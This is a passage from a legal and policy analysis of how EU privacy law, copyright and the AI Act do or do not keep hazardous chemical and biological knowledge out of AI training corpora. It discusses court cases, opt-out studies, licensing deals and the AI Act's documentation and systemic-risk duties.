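Suppose a developer's crawler collects C. The post gives the hobbyist's real name, mentions their town and describes in detail what they did with the chemicals. The developer wants to build a general chatbot, which is a legitimate purpose, but it would struggle to show that the chatbot needs the hobbyist's name, so it should probably mask the name. The hobbyist posted publicly, which favours the developer when its interests are weighed against the hobbyist's, though less so if the hobbyist was a teenager at the time. If the post describes burns from an accident, that is health data, but the hobbyist has arguably made it public.

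Article 10 could also apply, because it restricts the processing of data about criminal convictions and offences, and work with certain chemicals is a crime in many countries. This is a rare GDPR trigger related to hazard. It is unclear whether the rule covers an admission that no court or prosecutor has examined. Even if it does, the restriction would no longer apply once nobody could identify the hobbyist.

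The developer can comply in several ways, with very different effects on the text:

| What stays in the corpus | Is it personal data? | Are the instructions still there? |
|---|---|---|
| The original post | Yes | Yes |
| The post without the name and town | Probably, if a search for one of its sentences finds the original | Yes |
| A paraphrase of the chemistry alone | No | Yes |
| The name, town and accident, without the chemistry | Yes | No |

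The paraphrase is the most hazardous of the versions that the GDPR doesn't cover at all. It may even be easier to follow than the original, because a model has tidied up an amateur's writing. Many developers already rephrase web text to make synthetic data, so they could produce this version without thinking about privacy or danger.

The hobbyist could also ask the developer to erase the data. The right to erasure covers only data about the hobbyist, so the developer could comply by producing the paraphrase. A neighbour who feared an explosion would have no such right unless the post mentioned them.

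Across a whole corpus, the presence of an identifiable person is a poor sign of hazard. A rule that removed every document naming someone would remove A, B and C, but also nearly all news, biography and academic writing, so its recall and false-positive rate would both be high. It might miss the worst material more often than average, because people who publish attack instructions have good reason to stay anonymous. In practice, the legitimate-interest basis allows most documents that name someone to stay in the corpus, so recall and the false-positive rate are both low.

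### Human genetic data

Privacy law might do more to restrict hazardous raw data when the data comes from people. The GDPR treats genetic data as sensitive, and Article 9(4) lets member states add further conditions. Repositories therefore often release individual people's genomes only after a committee has reviewed who wants the data and why, so a general web crawler can't collect them.

Some of this data may be dangerous as well as private. Records that link people's genes to how severely an infection affected them help researchers find treatments. They could also help a specialised model predict whom a pathogen would harm. An access committee set up to protect patients would keep these records from anyone trying to download them anonymously.

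The overlap between personal and hazardous data is narrow, though. Most human genetic data has no obvious use in a weapon, so privacy controls restrict a great deal of harmless data for each hazardous record. They also don't cover data that can't be linked to an identifiable person. Researchers routinely publish tables that give only the average effect of each gene variant across thousands of patients. Such a table may be anonymous, yet the averages are the information that would be useful for a model to learn.

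Pathogen data mostly falls outside these controls, even when it comes from a patient. A swab from an infected person contains human and viral genetic material, and laboratories commonly remove the human sequences to protect the patient before they publish the viral ones. Document D, the table of measurements on pathogen variants, contains nothing about any person. If someone added the patients' ages and hospitals, the GDPR might apply, but the laboratory could take the table back outside its scope by deleting those two columns.

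### Remedies, and how authorities have used them

People can object to the use of their data for reasons particular to their situation. The company must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue, and in some circumstances people can also have the data erased. Authorities can go further by ordering erasure, limiting or banning processing, and imposing fines. The EDPB considers that if a company trained a model on unlawfully processed data, an authority could order it to erase that data from the dataset. If that is impossible, and the measure is proportionate, the authority could order it to erase the whole dataset or the model itself.

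Of these remedies, only deleting the model would reliably remove hazardous knowledge it has already learned. The developer could still train a replacement on the same chemistry with the names removed. Deleting an open-weight model also wouldn't remove the copies other people had already downloaded.

No European data protection authority appears to have ordered the deletion of a frontier model. Several have ordered Clearview AI, which built a face-recognition system from scraped photographs, to delete data about residents of their countries. In 2024 X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok model after Ireland's authority took it to court.

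The most prominent case against a language model developer began in March 2023, when the Italian authority, the Garante, temporarily banned OpenAI from processing Italian users' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks, then restored it with clearer information and a way to opt out of training. The Garante continued its investigation and fined the company €15 million in its *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024). It found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on users' personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis and had broken its transparency obligations, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024). The Garante also objected that OpenAI hadn't notified it of a data breach.

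In March 2025, a court in Rome suspended the decision that imposed the fine, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision entirely a year later.

The judge decided the case on jurisdiction alone. OpenAI had established its European headquarters in Ireland during the investigation, and the GDPR gives the lead in cross-border cases to the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment. The legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga stress that the court never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR (PPC Land, *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed*, 2026). The judgment leaves open whether OpenAI had a valid legal basis for training ChatGPT.

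In May 2025 a German court, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne, did consider the substance of a similar question, when a consumer organisation asked it to stop Meta from training AI on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court refused. It accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, saw no milder alternative that would be equally effective, and struck the balance in Meta's favour. Meta had announced its plans, let users opt out and taken steps to make individuals harder to identify. Users' posts can also contain sensitive details about other people, but the court thought the prohibition on processing those details would apply only once the person concerned asked for removal. The court examined the case only summarily in an urgent proceeding, so its ruling doesn't settle the law for other courts. The safeguards that helped Meta all protect people who appear in posts, and Meta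 could have adopted them without removing any hazardous instructions.

Authorities enforce the duty to assess risks in advance. In July 2026 the Garante imposed a €158,000 fine on the operator of Character.AI, a service for chatting with virtual characters, partly because the company had prepared its impact assessment late. In *AI*, the news agency Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor also listed problems with information for users, the company's EU representative, age checks and the protection of minors.

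### What the Digital Omnibus would change

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would make it easier to train on personal data. A new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests to build and run AI systems. A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that ends up in training sets, as ztfr.eu explains in *The Digital Omnibus and AI*. The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information wouldn't necessarily count as personal for every organisation just because someone could identify the person.

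The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor opposed the new definition. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they considered Article 88c unnecessary because Opinion 28/2024 already accepts legitimate interests as a legal basis. If lawmakers kept the article, the two bodies wanted it to clarify the balancing assessment, the right to object and what developers must tell people.

Member states changed their position on Article 88c during 2026. They explicitly opposed it in their April draft, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In June, Denmark complained in the Council of the EU's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) that removing the article left little real simplification for AI. The Irish presidency had brought the idea back by September, and the Council's position, agreed on 21 October,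 includes it as Article 88bis.

The privacy group noyb argues in *AI* (2026) that the new article would make AI training automatically lawful, with companies' interests generally overriding people's rights, and that its safeguards merely repeat existing duties. Cornelißen argues in *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) that the balancing test remains because the article refers to Article 6(1)(f). Cornelißen's reading fits the cross-reference better, but a company would still pass the balancing test more easily when the law names its activity as a legitimate interest. The right to object is also weaker than in the Commission's version, which would have let people opt out without giving a reason.

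The Council kept the existing definition of personal data but added a rule that coded data isn't personal for a third party that can't identify the people behind it. A developer that buys coded records might therefore fall outside the GDPR even though the seller is covered.

The Council's position would allow incidental leftovers of sensitive data but not its deliberate collection. A developer that found such data would have to delete it or, if deletion was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. A legislature could write a rule on hazardous knowledge in much the same form, with a duty to act on the content of a corpus and a fallback for a model that has already learned the material. But this duty covers only the categories of data in Article 9, so a developer would have to remove a stranger's diagnosis from C but could leave hazardous chemistry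 in it.

Some governments wanted to go further in the companies' favour. Germany proposed limiting people's rights to information, correction and erasure against AI developers, according to noyb's *KI* (2026). Germany eventually voted against the Council's position, along with Austria and Estonia, and its main complaint was weak protection for trade secrets. Spain, however, wanted to keep requiring companies to justify any use of real people's data, Ströbele Romero reported before the vote.

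Parliament's latest text is still the June draft report, to which members tabled more than 1,500 amendments. Marina Kaljurand, a Social Democrat and one of the two lead negotiators, rejects any compromise on data protection. The other, Aura Salla of the EPP, wants real deregulation and thinks Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it lets them use data. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, written before Parliament's negotiations paused, Rudl (2026) expected Parliament to have a position in February 2027.

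## Copyright: opt-outs, licences and pirated books

Almost all documents in a training corpus have an author, including the many that don't mention anyone by name. Copyright arises automatically in any text that reflects its author's own creative choices, and in the EU it lasts until 70 years after the author's death. Building a corpus involves copying billions of these texts. Copyright therefore gives someone legal rights over nearly every page, and some rightholders have used those rights to bar AI crawlers from whole websites.

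### Words and the facts behind them

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something and leaves the content free for others to use. Article 9(2) of TRIPS, the 1994 intellectual property treaty that binds members of the World Trade Organization, extends protection to "expressions and not to ideas, procedures, methods of operation or mathematical concepts". Copyright does not cover a laboratory technique, because it is a procedure, or how a virus enters a cell, because that is a fact and has no author.

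The EU's Court of Justice applied this rule to software in 2012, in *SAS Institute v World Programming*. World Programming bought licensed copies of SAS's statistics program, studied how it behaved and, without seeing its source code, wrote a competing program that did the same things. The Court held that copyright doesn't protect what a program does, because protecting it would let a company monopolise an idea. A competitor could still infringe copyright in SAS's user manual by copying passages that were the author's own intellectual creation, but it was free to build what the manual described.

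A microbiology textbook is in much the same position as that manual. If a developer has a model restate a page of technique as a plain list of steps, the list contains the same method but may contain none of the protected wording. A translation still needs permission, and so can a paraphrase that follows the original's structure and examples too closely. The developer also needs a legal basis for copying the original page in order to rephrase it. If the developer has one, the author's rights usually don't extend to the reworded version, however dangerous the method is.

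### Who may mine text

The legal basis for that first copy is usually one of two exceptions in the 2019 Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market. Both allow copying for text and data mining, which the directive defines as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" to generate information such as patterns and correlations.

For scientific research, Article 3 lets universities, research institutes, libraries and museums copy anything they have lawful access to, such as journals they subscribe to. Rightholders can't opt out, and Article 7 makes any contract term that contradicts the exception unenforceable. Legislators chose these rules mainly because researchers were unsure whether they could run software over papers their universities had already paid for, and because a right limited to research bodies seemed unlikely to cost publishers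 much. Publishers may still take measures to protect the "security and integrity" of their networks and databases, but this refers to overloaded or hacked servers, not biological security.

Article 4 allows everyone else, including AI companies, to mine works for any purpose, provided the works are lawfully accessible and the rightholder has not reserved the right to mine them. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. For a printed book, a statement on the copyright page may be enough, and Penguin Random House began adding one in 2024.

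Most online reservations use a site's robots.txt file, in which a publisher names a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot or Common Crawl's CCBot, and lists the parts of the site it should not visit. The site owner controls this file, so it may not reflect the author's wishes. It has no effect on copies of the same article elsewhere. It also usually applies to a whole site or folder, so a publisher that closes its virology journal to crawlers has probably closed unrelated material too.

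The research exception matters for hazardous knowledge because universities and institutes train many of the specialised biological models. Their laboratories may mine every virology paper in their library's collection, even if the publishers object. The exception covers research bodies with lawful access, regardless of what the papers contain.

### Three unfinished cases

Courts are still working out how these exceptions apply to AI. The three leading European cases point in different directions, and none is final.

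**GEMA v OpenAI.** GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs that ChatGPT repeated almost word for word. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court found for GEMA. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the judges found that the models contained the lyrics in reproducible form and treated this memorisation as itself a copy. The court also held that the mining exception covers copies made in building a dataset but not those made in training the model, according to a summary in Gesetze Bayern (2025), Bavaria's official database of laws and judgments. OpenAI appealed in December 2025, and the case is before Munich's higher court.

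If that view prevails, a developer will need licences for a great deal of text. A publisher could also demand action if a model had memorised a laboratory protocol verbatim, since the model itself would contain an infringing copy. However, the developer might not have to remove the protocol from the model. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* mentions filters that block reproductions as one way to comply, alongside licensing and retraining. A filtered model could still explain the protocol in different words. Textbook chapters are also harder to memorise than popular lyrics, which appear on thousands of pages.

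The same chamber largely upheld GEMA's claims against Suno, a music generator, in July 2026. As SKW Schwarz's *GEMA v. Suno* (2026) explains, the chamber even applied US law to the training and found no fair use, the US defence for some unlicensed copying.

**Kneschke v LAION.** Robert Kneschke, a photographer, sued LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures from a photo agency's website while building a public dataset for AI training. The website's terms said in ordinary English that automated downloading was prohibited. In December 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled for LAION on both exceptions, according to the law firm Freshfields. LAION counted as a research body, so no opt-out could bind it. The agency's opt-out also failed under Article 4, because a sentence in a website's terms wasn't machine-readable.

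The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's top civil court, heard the further appeal in September 2026. *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the court was poised to refer the dispute to the EU's Court of Justice. *Fotos für KI-Training* (Zeitgeistish, 2026) gives 17 December as the date of the German court's decision.

**Like Company v Google** is the first generative AI case to reach the EU's Court of Justice. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, complains that Google's Gemini chatbot reused its news articles. An Advocate General, an independent adviser to the Court, delivered a non-binding opinion on 3 November 2026, but the judges have not ruled yet.

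In that opinion, Maciej Szpunar advises the Court not to answer the questions about training, because nothing suggests that Google trained Gemini on these articles. He answers them anyway for completeness, and concludes that the mining exception generally permits training on protected works (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). This contradicts the Munich court. If the judges follow his advice not to answer, they will not resolve the disagreement, and the LAION case may be the next chance to do so.

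His treatment of the chatbot's answers matters more for hazardous knowledge. Publishers have no monopoly on the facts they report. An answer can infringe if it reuses an article's way of telling the story so recognisably that the user no longer needs the original, or if the chatbot got the article by evading a paywall or other technical block. A chatbot that states the facts in its own words is much less likely to infringe. The case concerns a special right of press publishers rather than ordinary copyright, but neither protects facts. Copyright is therefore least able to restrict a hazardous fact when it is reworded.

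Szpunar (2026) writes in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that AI's consequences are so far-reaching that "intellectual property law can only address a small fraction ...".

### The settlement over pirated books

The largest copyright payment by an AI company so far was over how the company obtained books. American authors sued Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that it was fair use to train on books and to scan printed books the company had bought, but not to keep a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million books, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but did not have to withdraw or retrain a model.

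European law reaches a similar result more directly, because both text and data mining exceptions require lawful access, which a pirate library doesn't provide. In either system, a company can fix the problem by buying the book. The bought copy contains the same laboratory techniques as the pirated scan, in cleaner text.

### How much text opt-outs remove

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, few websites had any rule about AI crawlers. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited about 14,000 web domains that supply three major training corpora. It found that within a year, robots.txt restrictions had closed off at least 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and at least 28% of those from its most actively maintained and important sources. Websites' terms of service restricted about 45% of C4.

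The LAION case is important because of that gap between 5% and 45%. If only machine-readable signals count, as the Hamburg court held, developers in the EU can ignore most of the objections that Longpre and colleagues found. If plain-language terms count too, developers might need permission to use nearly half of such a corpus. That would be a huge change for publishers, but it would not single out dangerous pages, because lawyers don't consider which pages are dangerous when they write a website's terms.

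Blocking has become easier since then. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for about a fifth of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges crawlers for access. Later that year a group of publishers and technology companies launched Really Simple Licensing, a standard that lets a site state its price and terms in machine-readable form. Both tools let sites offer paid access to crawlers they would otherwise block.

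### What a model loses when developers honour opt-outs

In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), researchers at two Swiss universities, measured how much data is lost by honouring opt-outs. They took FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages drawn from Common Crawl, and removed every site whose robots.txt file, as of January 2025, blocked any of a list of well-known AI crawlers. This reduced the number of tokens by 8%. Common Crawl checks robots.txt only when it visits a page, so its older snapshots still hold pages from sites that have since opted out.

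They then trained one language model on each version. Both models had 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and were trained on 100 billion tokens. On ten tests of general knowledge and common sense, the model trained without the opted-out sites averaged 42.8% and the model trained with them averaged 42.5%, a difference no larger than noise. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6%.

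The team ran another experiment to test specialised knowledge. They took a model trained only on the permitted text and trained several versions of it further. One version received only more permitted text, while the others also received opted-out pages from a single field, such as news or medicine. They did this once with a short training run and once with a long one.

| Test | Total training | Permitted text only | With opted-out medical sites |
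|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on biomedical research papers | 100 billion tokens | 57.4% | 57.0% |
| Questions on biomedical research papers | 1.7 trillion tokens | 61.4% | 63.0% |
| Public-health and scientific claims | 100 billion tokens | 41.5% | 42.1% |
| Public-health and scientific claims | 1.7 trillion tokens | 44.5% | 46.9% |

Fan and colleagues conclude that opt-outs leave a model with somewhat less medical knowledge, but they found no consistent effect for news or mathematics. The long runs support this conclusion. Adding news or mathematics pages moved the score on research papers by only 0.2 points in either direction, so the 1.6-point gain from adding medical pages probably isn't chance. The short runs are much less convincing, and on one test the medical pages appeared to lower the score slightly.

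This is the best case for copyright as a hazard control, because medicine, the one field where opt-outs had an effect, is close to the biology that worries security specialists. But the effect was small, and a model that loses a point or two on medical questions retains nearly all of its knowledge. Of the nine medical sites in the experiment, only BioMed Central and JAMA Network mainly publish research, while WebMD, Healthline and several others explain illnesses to patients. None of the tests was about weapons, so the experiment can't show what happened to hazardous knowledge. Larger models memorise more readily, so the loss might be greater at frontier scale, as Fan and colleagues acknowledge.

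They also looked for documents that shared a run of 50 words with pages from particular sites. Leaving out opted-out sites reduced the share of documents that overlapped with the *New York Times* from 0.354% to 0.267%, a fall of about a quarter. For Medical Xpress, which carries many press releases, the share fell by only 9%. Little disappeared because blogs and other sites that hadn't opted out had republished the text. This test counts only near-verbatim copies. Facts restated in other words remain at a higher rate, but nobody has measured how much higher.

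Developers can honour opt-outs and still train a large model. *Apertus* (2025) presents the Swiss model whose training data Altemir Mariñas and colleagues indexed. The model's developers applied the opt-outs of early 2025 retroactively to crawls from earlier years, and had enough data left to train 70 billion parameters on about 15 trillion tokens. This is probably the most thorough attempt at legal exclusion in any large model. Yet when Altemir Mariñas and colleagues searched the data for weapons-related terms, they found millions of documents, most of them harmless. Nobody has counted how many such documents the opt-outs removed, but a developer can evidently respect every robots.txt file and still keep plenty of text on dangerous subjects.

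### Does licensing limit hazard?

Copyright may not keep more hazardous knowledge out of models as licensing spreads, because publishers want to sell access to their work. It is plausible that developers will lose free access to specialist publishers. But even if those publishers hold the most useful hazardous knowledge, developers could still buy licences to it.

The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that GEMA, for example, wants licence fees for training and for outputs, so if it wins, the lyrics will probably stay in the models and AI companies will pay for them. In *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes* (2026), the legal scholar Thibault Schrepel argues that Szpunar's whole opinion depends on publishers being able to bargain with AI companies, which no competition authority has found to be the case. The dispute is about who gets paid and how much bargaining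 power they have. Some rightholders, such as novelists who don't want a machine to imitate them, refuse on principle, but they are seeking control over their work.

Academic publishers began selling training data to AI companies early. In 2024 Informa, the owner of Taylor & Francis, announced a deal with Microsoft worth an initial $10 million or more, and Wiley reported $23 million from licensing academic books to an AI company. These deals supply the specialist books and papers behind paywalls that are hardest to crawl, as clean text with the tables and headings intact. Fan and colleagues suggest that models may benefit from high-quality copyrighted sources late in training, particularly in specialised fields. A developer that wants a better medical model therefore has a reason to buy the material that opt-outs removed from crawling. Licensing could easily leave a frontier model with more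 specialist biology than free crawling did.

Much hazardous knowledge also lies outside this market. Open-access papers carry licences that allow reuse. Patent applications must describe an invention well enough for a skilled person to carry it out, and patent offices publish them by law, though governments can keep some inventions with military uses secret. Reports by US federal employees have no copyright in the United States. If a publisher refuses to license its handbook on a method, the developer may well find the method in an old patent.

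Duplicates make opt-outs much less effective, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose opt-outs remove 8% of harmless documents but 16% of hazardous ones, because opted-out sites lean towards medicine. Recall is then 16%, which is better than chance. But if a fact appears in five documents on unconnected sites, the chance that all five disappear is 0.16 to the fifth power, or about one in 10,000. In practice the sites would have some connection, which raises the chance somewhat. For a fact that appears in only one document, the chance is the full 16%. Opt-outs are therefore most likely to remove knowledge that is both specialised and rare, and some of the most hazardous material is both.

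### Safety terms in a licence

One advantage of a licence over an opt-out is that it involves a buyer, a seller and a list of works, and a scientific publisher has editors who can recognise a dangerous chapter. The publisher could leave a few hundred dangerous titles out of the licence. It could also license them only for a model that the developer restricts to vetted scientists, or require the developer to run a hazard filter over everything it receives and let an auditor check that it has done so.

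Copyright law would allow all of this, since a rightholder may refuse a licence for almost any reason. If only a tiny fraction of biomedical articles are hazardous, as Marshall and colleagues estimate, a publisher could withhold them and hardly affect the price of a licence.

It is hard to tell whether any publisher has done so, because the contracts are mostly confidential. Informa's announcement of the Microsoft deal mentions limits on verbatim extracts and the importance of citations, both of which protect the publisher. Dataset licences offer a closer precedent. In 2023 the Allen Institute for AI released Dolma, a large open training corpus, under a licence that prohibited certain uses, including military weapons. It replaced this with an ordinary open-data licence in 2024. The original terms restricted only how people used the corpus, so the developer of a general chatbot could have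 complied with them and still trained on every hazardous page.

Safety terms would face several legal obstacles too. A contract binds only the parties that sign it, so a rival publisher could sell a similar handbook without conditions. Creative Commons licences, the standard form for open-access papers, don't let a publisher add restrictions, and nobody can revoke them for copies already in circulation. In the EU, Article 7 prevents a publisher that sells a university access to its journals from enforcing a term against mining them for research, even if the publisher's motive is safety. The publisher could keep the dangerous articles out of the subscription, but then human researchers would lose access to them as well.

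A legislature could remove that last obstacle with a narrow exception to Article 7 for hazardous works, but copyright law has no procedure or institution for deciding which works qualify.

### The article and the textbook

A developer can lawfully copy Document A, the open-access virology article, without the mining exception because its licence permits copying. The article might still drop out of a corpus by accident. BioMed Central, an open-access publisher, is one of the opted-out sites in Fan and colleagues' experiment, so a crawler that obeys robots.txt would skip an article like A there. But the licence also lets anyone host another copy, and public archives of biomedical papers routinely do, so the developer could still get A from another site.

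Copyright excludes document B, at least in its present form. The developer has no lawful access to a pirated textbook, so neither exception applies, and the publisher could sue for damages and have the file destroyed. B is the first of the four documents that any of these laws clearly keeps out of a corpus. But the same rule excludes every pirated novel and cookbook, so it doesn't specifically target hazardous content.

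The publisher of B can also reverse the exclusion by selling a licence. If it includes the textbook in a package of 5,000 science titles for an AI company, the chapter on technique enters the corpus lawfully, and in a better copy than the pirated scan. If the publisher refuses to sell, the developer can look for the same techniques in open lecture notes, patents and other textbooks, since no author owns the techniques themselves. The developer can't lawfully have a model rephrase the pirated copy, because doing so involves copying the book, but this would be hard to prove once the author's wording is gone.

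The hobbyist owns the copyright in document C, but in practice the forum's robots.txt file determines whether a crawler may take the post. Large forums also sell their users' posts to AI companies. Document D, the table of pathogen measurements, consists mostly of facts, which copyright does not protect. A separate EU right protects some databases against wholesale copying, but it rewards investment in collecting existing data, so a laboratory that produces its own measurements may not qualify.

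## The EU AI Act: describing training data and managing systemic risk

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, is the first law in this comparison written with weapons in mind. Its recitals list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and offensive cyber capabilities among the dangers of advanced models. The Act also makes developers keep records of their training data, which a regulator could in principle use to check how well they manage these dangers. But the duty to keep records is in Article 53, on transparency, which applies to almost every general-purpose model on the EU market, while the duty to manage the dangers is in Article 55, on safety, which applies only to the most capable models. Neither article instructs developers to remove hazardous text from their training data.

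### Records for the regulator, a summary for the public

Article 53 requires a developer to write technical documentation and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. For training data, Annex XI says the documentation must include "the type and provenance of data and curation methodologies", with cleaning and filtering as examples of curation. The developer must also record how much data it used, how it obtained and selected the data, and how it tried to detect unsuitable sources. AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a standard form that developers may use for this documentation.

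The annex only requires developers to describe their filtering. A developer that filtered for hazardous content should say so, but one that didn't can comply by describing its spam filter. The annex also doesn't define an unsuitable source, and the ordinary meaning of the words would cover both a site full of attack instructions and a site full of gibberish.

Article 53 also requires a policy for complying with copyright law, including opt-outs, and a "sufficiently detailed" public summary of the training content. Developers must write the summary on the template that the European Commission published in July 2025. It covers every stage of training and every kind of data, but the level of detail varies with the source:

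| Source of the data | What the public summary must contain |
|---|---|
| Free public datasets | A name and link for each "large" dataset, and a general description of the rest |
| Data licensed from rightholders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images, video or audio |
| Other private datasets | Names if they are already public knowledge, otherwise a general description |
| The developer's own crawling | The crawlers' names and behaviour, the dates, the kinds of site, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
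| Users' data | The products it came from |
| Synthetic data | The models that generated it |
| Anything else, such as scanned books | A short description |

Small companies can list fewer domains. The developer reports the total amount of text in one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. It doesn't have to disclose the data mixture.

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data of the same kind that the developer used. For a developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text, the limit is 300 billion tokens. A collection of 30 million research papers, at 10,000 tokens each, would reach but not exceed that limit, so the developer could call it "scientific text" without naming it.

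The Commission chose these levels of detail partly to protect trade secrets. It asks least about licensed data because the rightholders already know what they licensed. But a biosecurity specialist can't tell from a ticked box which microbiology textbooks a developer licensed.

The summary is mainly meant to help people enforce their legal rights, especially copyright holders and people whose personal data is in the corpus. The Commission also hopes that researchers will use it to study the risks of training data, but the summary form has no question about hazardous knowledge. In the closest one, providers give a general description of their measures to remove illegal content. The Commission calls such measures "advisable" when a corpus is likely to contain illegal material, particularly child sexual abuse material, terrorist content and unauthorised copies of protected works.

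Terrorist content overlaps with hazardous knowledge. The EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online covers instructions for making weapons or hazardous substances if their purpose is to contribute to a terrorist offence. It exempts material published for education or research. The regulation would therefore cover a terrorist group's attack manual but not a virology paper that contained more useful information.

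### What Article 55 requires of the most capable models

Under Article 55, developers must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", including the sources of those risks. A systemic risk is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm, for example to public health or security. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. The experts who drafted the detailed safety guidance assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

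That guidance is the safety chapter of the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). A company can comply with the Act in other ways, and following the Code isn't conclusive proof of compliance.

Signatories must examine four risks for every model: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. The first includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" and significantly increasing the harm an attack could do. The cyberattack risk is described in similar terms, with automated discovery of software flaws as an example.

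For each risk, the company gathers background information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It then compares the model with capability levels it defined in advance. It may go ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable with a margin for error. Otherwise it must add safeguards, restrict or withhold the model as necessary, and assess it again.

Training data has a small part in this process. A company may review its data when it gathers background information, although the Code's example of such a review is a search for signs of tampering. Later, the Code lists "filtering and cleaning training data" first among possible safeguards, which also include monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. The Code doesn't recommend filtering over the others, and the Act doesn't require it. The Code's example of data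 to filter is material that might give a model bad tendencies, not information about weapons.

For some models, though, the Code may come close to requiring companies to filter hazardous knowledge from the training data. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the Code's examples of such pressure include fine-tuning, the further training that can remove a model's refusals. The company must also take account of how it releases the model. If it publishes the parameters, it can't monitor what others do with them on their own computers or limit access later. If tests show that such a model would give serious help with a biological weapon, the company has to keep the parameters private or remove the knowledge from the model, and filtering the training data is an obvious way to remove it.

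This is a good argument, but it applies only if the tests find a dangerous capability. It is also much weaker for a company that runs the model on its own servers and can use other safeguards. In addition, one of the Code's recitals encourages methods that reduce biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", which counts against deleting whole fields of biology from the training data.

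*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission) lists 21 signatories to the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Euronews (2025) reported that Meta refused to sign and claimed that the Code restricts innovation. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which develop leading Chinese open-weight models, aren't on the list either. Companies that haven't signed must still comply with the Act for any model they place on the EU market, but they haven't made the Code's commitments. The legal argument for filtering open-weight models' training data is therefore weakest against several of the companies that release them.

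### From a data record to a demand

The AI Office could use the two articles together if, for example, a signatory released an open-weight model well above the compute threshold and the Office suspected that the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

1. The Office asks for the technical documentation under Article 91. It learns that the company bought a large package of microbiology textbooks and filtered its corpus for spam, duplicates and personal data, but not for hazard.
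2. It compares this with the company's risk assessment. Signatories must send the Office a Model Report that describes the training data in general terms, and each safeguard along with its limitations. In this case, the company relies on refusals.
3. The Office evaluates the model under Article 92, for which it can demand access and appoint independent experts. They check whether the model still gives dangerous help once someone has removed its refusals.
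4. If the evaluation raises a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can request mitigation under Article 93. It can also talk things over with the company first and make any commitments binding. The company might commit to filtering the corpus for its next model.
5. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

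Article 93 also lets the Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Commission can demand mitigation only on the basis of an evaluation's results, so the AI Office can't order a company to filter its training data just because the company's records show no filter. The Office can use the records to decide where to look, but they don't prove that the model is dangerous, since it may have learned little from the textbooks.

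### Where the chain may break

Outsiders can do little to start such an investigation, because a scientist who reads the public summary won't see the textbooks in it and so has nothing to report. Trade secrets are less of an obstacle for the Office, which can demand confidential documentation as long as it keeps the contents confidential.

The documentation may still be too coarse to reveal hazardous content. Annex XI requires developers to describe the main characteristics of the data but not to list individual documents. "Eight trillion tokens of filtered web pages" could accurately describe a corpus that contains every hazardous page on the web. The Office could ask follow-up questions, but a developer that used a model to rephrase source texts may no longer know where a given passage came from.

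Developers of free and open-source models don't have to write the technical documentation unless the model poses a systemic risk, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary. Lenhart, Adams and colleagues, who compare legal definitions of AI models, think the exemption recognizes that open development is already somewhat transparent. That reasoning makes sense for software, where anyone can read the source code, but a developer can publish a model's parameters without its training data, and nobody can get a list of the training documents from the parameters.

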